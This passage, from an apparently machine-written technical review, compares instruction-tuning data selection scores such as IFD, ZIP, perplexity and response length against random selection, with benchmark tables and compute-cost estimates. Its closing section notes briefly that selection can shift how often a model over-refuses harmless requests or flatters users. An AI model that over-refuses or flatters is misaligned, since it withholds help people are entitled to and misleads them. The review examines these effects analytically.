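| ZIP | 58.76 | 52.89 | 60.50 | 54.59 |
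| Longest within clusters | 58.20 | 56.23 | 58.58 | 55.51 |

The random draws differ by up to 2.4 points, as large as many of the gains papers report over a single random subset.

IFD did worse than all five random draws in three of the four settings. Xia, Yu and colleagues report that the instructions it selected from OpenHermes averaged only 42 tokens. A short instruction usually gives little information about a long response, so selecting for uninformative instructions tends to favour short ones. Their description of IFD leaves out the cut-off at 1. If they didn't apply it, the top of their ranking would include the pairs that Li and colleagues discard as mismatched, and the comparison wouldn't be a fair test of IFD.

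The study's surprisal score is called "cross-entropy", but its formula gives total surprisal, which favours long responses, so the study doesn't test perplexity. When this score was used to select data from OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B scored 55% on school mathematics, compared with about 82% for random selection.

ZIP has the best record of the three information scores. Its average lead over the random mean is about 0.8 points, and on WildChat it beat every random draw for both models. But Xia, Yu and colleagues report that no method was significantly better than random selection. Their significance test had little chance of finding a difference because, as they describe it, the test pools scores from different benchmarks, and these vary far more between benchmarks (from about 35 to 82 for Qwen2-7B) than between selection methods. Five random draws are also too few to establish ZIP's lead, since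 a method no better than random would beat all five about one time in six. ZIP took about seven days to select 50,000 examples.

Near-duplicates and narrow coverage explain part of the poor results. When Xia, Yu and colleagues clustered OpenHermes and took the highest-scoring examples from each cluster, results for total surprisal improved by 3.2 points with Qwen2-7B and 4.9 with Llama3-8B. Results for IFD improved by 2.4 points with Llama3-8B but fell by half a point with Qwen2-7B. All four results were still below the random mean.

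*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested selection methods on a pool of more than five million examples. Random selection beat all but two of the methods. The best method, RDS+, compares representations of the candidates with those of examples from a target task, so it isn't an information-theoretic score.

### Changing the pool and the budget

A score that works for one selection size may fail for another. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) trained LLaMA-7B on selections of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples from four pools. They tested selection by IFD, by longest response, by GPT-3.5 ratings, and by DEITA, which combines ratings with a check for similar examples. They did not test perplexity or ZIP. They drew each random baseline three times and used AlpacaEval win rates corrected for length.

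Only DEITA consistently beat random selection on AlpacaEval. On Dolly, a pool of 15,000 pairs that Databricks employees wrote, IFD was the best strategy at a budget of 5,000 and the worst at 10,000. Any two selections of 10,000 from this pool share at least 5,000 examples, so the models' training data can't have differed much at that budget. The reversal may be mostly noise, but then IFD's win at 5,000 may be noise too.

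The choice of benchmark also changed the result. Random selection was clearly the worst method on MMLU, a knowledge test, but competitive on the average of a larger set of tests. Win rates on AlpacaEval were almost unrelated to accuracy on IFEval, the instruction-following test, and the correlation was close to negative at the largest budget. A developer who tested on only one of these two benchmarks could choose a selection rule that scores poorly on the other.

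One result favours the selection methods. Diddee and Ippolito also removed from each pool every example that any strategy had selected, then drew random examples from the rest. Models trained on these leftovers did worse than the others in most tests, so the strategies, taken together, do find useful examples. The experiment doesn't show which strategies found them. The removed examples include the longest responses and those with the highest ratings, so IFD may have contributed little.

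### A later test on a mixed pool

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested three information scores on a pool of 90,000 examples, a third of them from Alpaca and a third from OpenHermes. One is IFD. Another is varentropy, the variance of surprisal under the model's prediction for the next token:

$$V = \sum_v p(v)\big(\log p(v) + H\big)^2,$$

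averaged over the response. Varentropy is zero when all the possible tokens are equally likely, because they then have the same surprisal, and higher when the model mixes likely and unlikely options. The last is the entropy of the words in an example, which doesn't involve a model. An example with many different words scores highly, and this again favours long texts.

Each rule kept half the pool, which for all three scores worked better than keeping 10% or 30% in a trial with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The figures are averages over tests of science, mathematics, reasoning and knowledge:

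| Training data | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 17.91 | 38.83 | 45.36 |
| Random half | 18.83 | 39.39 | 45.03 |
| Highest IFD | 14.96 | 31.94 | 31.29 |
| Highest varentropy | 15.12 | 35.02 | 43.45 |
| Highest word entropy | 18.34 | 38.06 | 40.96 |

All three scores did worse than random selection for all three models. Most of IFD's shortfall for the Qwen models comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Qwen2.5-3B solved 21% with IFD and 65% with random selection. A worked solution reuses the numbers and names in its problem, so the problem makes the solution much easier to predict, and the ratio is low. Keeping the highest ratios may therefore remove much of the mathematics from a mixed pool. Wu and colleagues' formula also doesn't include the cut-off at 1, so mismatched pairs may have hurt the result too.

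Wu and colleagues used these scores as baselines for a different method, which searches for good sequences of filters. The search beat random selection for all three models, but it had 15 attempts per model, scored on the same benchmarks reported in the results, while each simple rule had one. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the main reported result was the median of three runs. The sequence behind it first dropped the 10% of examples with the lowest word entropy, then filtered for relevance, removed near-duplicates and chose at random from the rest. An information score may therefore be more useful for removing the worst examples than for picking the best ones, but Wu and colleagues didn't test the sequence without its entropy step.

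Across 107 of the subsets their search tested, the share of the pool's tokens in the subset had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the final score. The correlation was −0.21 for average IFD and −0.34 for average varentropy. The amount of text predicted performance better than either information score, which is a good reason to match subsets by token count.

This test didn't include perplexity or ZIP. The main evidence on perplexity is still the results from Su, Yin and Liu and their colleagues, described in earlier sections. In those results, its usefulness depended on the domain and on whether they selected examples with high or low perplexity.

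### Keeping the longest responses

In tests by Xia, Yu and colleagues on OpenHermes and WildChat, the strongest rule for Llama3-8B was to cluster the examples and select by token length within each cluster, in proportion to the cluster's size. This simple rule beat the random mean by 3.2 points on OpenHermes and 2.2 on WildChat, where it also beat the full pool. For Qwen2-7B, it gained 0.1 points on one pool and lost 0.6 on the other. The researchers suggest that weaker base models benefit most from long texts.

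The experiments did not control for the number of tokens. Every method selected 10,000 examples, so the length rule gave the model many more tokens than random selection did. The experiments also did not include random selection within the same clusters, which would have separated the effect of length from that of even coverage.

Without clustering, choosing the longest responses is less reliable. It did not consistently beat random selection in Diddee and Ippolito's tests. In Su and colleagues' experiments, it doubled random selection's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval but lost 7 points in mathematics. In *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025) selected 100,000 examples from a mixed pool of 707,000 and trained five base models. Their own method, which rates difficulty and quality separately for each type of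 task, did better on average than the longest responses, DEITA and random selection. They then built a pool made up almost entirely of two types of task, and no method clearly beat random selection on it. They did not test any information scores.

The longest-response rule is still a useful baseline for more complicated scores because it takes almost no computation. If an information score does no better than the rule at the same number of tokens, a developer has no reason to compute it.

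### Ranking teachers instead of examples

IFD did much better at the related task of choosing a "teacher", the stronger model that developers often use to write the responses in a training set. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, gave the same 100,000 instructions to 19 teachers and trained five small base models on each teacher's responses. The largest teachers were often not the best. For example, responses from Llama-3.1-70B generally produced better models than those from Llama-3.1-405B.

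They then tested whether a dataset's average score could predict these results without any training. Performance was the mean of a length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval and an uncorrected one on Arena-Hard. These are the rank correlations between score and performance, averaged over the five base models:

| Average score of the dataset | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Reward adjusted for loss | 0.89 |
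| Reward, best of three reward models | 0.87 |
| IFD from the base model | 0.84 |
| IFD from GPT-2 | 0.76 |
| Response length | 0.59 |
| Perplexity from the base model | 0.43 |
| Perplexity from GPT-2 | 0.11 |

Xu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that IFD, perplexity and length all fail to predict which teachers are effective. That is fair for perplexity, but IFD from the base model had a high correlation of 0.84, beating two of the three reward models and coming close to the third.

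The top row is the paper's own measure, which divides a dataset's average reward by $1+3L$, where $L$ is the average loss of its responses under the base model. The idea is that a good response is more useful if the base model already predicts it fairly well. The adjustment adds little. It raised the average correlation from 0.87 to 0.89 with the best reward model, but lowered it from 0.804 to 0.798 with the next best.

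IFD ranks teachers well but examples badly, probably because all the teachers answered the same instructions, so differences between types of task cancel out. Within a pool, a request for a story gets a higher ratio than a request to edit a sentence, regardless of the quality of the responses. Averaging over 100,000 responses also removes most of the noise in individual scores. Some of the correlation may still come from length, since long responses tend to have high perplexity ratios and Arena-Hard's win rate had no correction for length.

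### When a score might still help

Selection may have more room to beat random sampling when the sample is small, because a few hundred random examples might miss whole kinds of task. Greedy Information Projection's lead over random selection was clearest at its smallest budgets. The number of examples probably matters more than the share of the pool. Xia, Yu and colleagues selected only about 1% of OpenHermes, but that was 10,000 examples, enough for a random sample to represent most of what the pool contains. However, Diddee and Ippolito found no consistent advantage for IFD even at 1,000 examples.

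Selection should also help more when the pool is noisy, because a random subset will have about the same share of bad examples as the pool. In the *Superfiltering* experiments, IFD's advantage over full-data training nearly disappeared once GPT-4 had rewritten Alpaca's responses. ZIP and total surprisal also did better relative to random selection on WildChat, which Xia, Yu and colleagues describe as the noisier of their two pools. But noise can't explain why IFD went from best to worst on Dolly, since the pool was the same at both budgets.

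A third defence is that the score has to fit the model that will train on the data. *Data-DPO* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a single training step lowers the target model's loss on each example in a sample, and trains a small network to predict which examples benefit most. It then adds a quality rating and a bonus for variety, and selects greedily. On a pool of image-and-text instructions, this beat random selection by 7 to 9 points at budgets of 5% to 15%, where 100 points is the performance of the full pool. Measuring the loss on the original model also worked better than using a copy already trained on 5% of the data. These results support matching the scorer to the target, but they are weaker evidence about entropy or mutual information, because the score measures a training effect and the ratings and variety bonus account for part of the gain. A poor match may explain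 a little of IFD's failure on OpenHermes and WildChat. Xia, Yu and colleagues describe using a copy of the target model, briefly trained on a small sample, as the scorer. That is a close match, but the *Data-DPO* result suggests that even brief training can make a scorer less suitable.

### What scoring costs

Tests at equal budgets leave out the computation needed for scoring, so they make the scores look better than they are. If a forward pass over the whole pool takes 2 units of computation, a training pass takes about 6, because computing gradients adds about 4. IFD needs two forward passes, one with the instructions and one without, which take 4 units. Training for three epochs (passes) on 10% of the pool takes another $3\times0.1\times6=1.8$ units, for a total of 5.8.

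Random selection has no scoring cost. Three epochs on the full pool would take 18 units, so the same 5.8 units would train on a random share of

$$\frac{5.8}{18}\approx 32\%.$$

A developer who wants to save computation should therefore compare the best 10% with a random 32%. This assumes that the selected examples are of average length. If they are twice as long, training on them takes 3.6 units and the random share rises to 42%.

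With three epochs of training, two scoring passes over the pool use as much computation as training on another 22% of it, regardless of how much is selected. This matters most for small selections. The computation needed to score the pool and train on a selected 1% could instead be used to train on a random 23%, while for a selected 50% the equivalent is a random 72%. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* found a similar pattern for RDS+, which was worth its extra computation only for selections of about 326,000 examples or more. At that size, roughly 6% of the pool, RDS+ scored 50.8 on average, compared with 50.9 for training on everything.

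A scoring model with a tenth of the target's parameters uses only about 0.4 units, which lowers the total to 2.2 and the random share to 12%. GPT-2 has less than a fiftieth of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model, so scoring with it takes almost no compute. However, using GPT-2 instead of the target model lost nearly half of IFD's advantage over random selection in the *Superfiltering* tests.

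Using one set of scores for ten training runs also reduces the compute to 2.2 units per run. Reusing scores makes sense for a developer testing training settings on one model. It is riskier after the pool has changed or across different models, because their rankings can differ.

Other methods need more compute. InstructDiff needs two forward passes and a lightly trained copy of the model. Training that copy for one pass over 10% of the pool adds at least 0.6 units. A method that computes a gradient for every example uses about 6 units per checkpoint, before any training on the selected data.

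Measured costs can be much higher than these estimates. Diddee and Ippolito report that scoring Alpaca with IFD cost \$111 in rented computing time, while training on all of Alpaca cost \$16. Scoring therefore cost about seven times as much as training, although by the count above it should cost about a fifth as much. The reason is probably inefficient software, and better code could make IFD scoring cheaper than full training. For DEITA, they report that faster software cut the time to rate 1,000 examples from 120 minutes to 2.

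Training on the full Alpaca pool costs \$16, so saving computation is a weak reason to select from it. A better model would be a stronger reason, but the independent tests don't show that IFD reliably produces one.

### Which outcomes were measured?

The comparisons with random selection mostly measure ability. Xia, Yu and colleagues tested reasoning, mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction-following, and Wu and colleagues tested similar skills along with problems about graphs. Diddee and Ippolito added chat win rates and LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise which response follows an instruction. On LLMBar, every selected subset, random or not, gave worse results than the full pool.

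None of these three studies tested whether the trained models refused harmful requests or answered harmless ones. The closest test to one of honesty was TruthfulQA, which Diddee and Ippolito averaged with tests of knowledge and reasoning. A model can avoid the common misconceptions in that test and still flatter users or claim to have done things it hasn't. The average would also hide a fall on TruthfulQA if other scores rose, as happened with SPICE.

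Selection could easily change how often a model refuses. Suppose 500 of a pool's 50,000 responses are short, standard refusals. A random 10% will contain about 50 of them. The longest-response rule and a rule based on total surprisal may each keep none. The perplexity version of IFD favours stock replies, so it could keep several hundred. A model trained on no refusals might comply with requests it should refuse, while one trained on several hundred might refuse harmless requests, even though the two could have identical scores in mathematics.

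*Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* found that refusals, verbosity and sycophancy changed when rules selected data during training. For scores computed before training, a developer can check for the most obvious problems by comparing the number of refusals, corrections of users' mistakes and admissions of uncertainty in the selected subset with the number in a random subset of the same size. This requires no training, but only tests of the trained model can show how its behaviour has changed.
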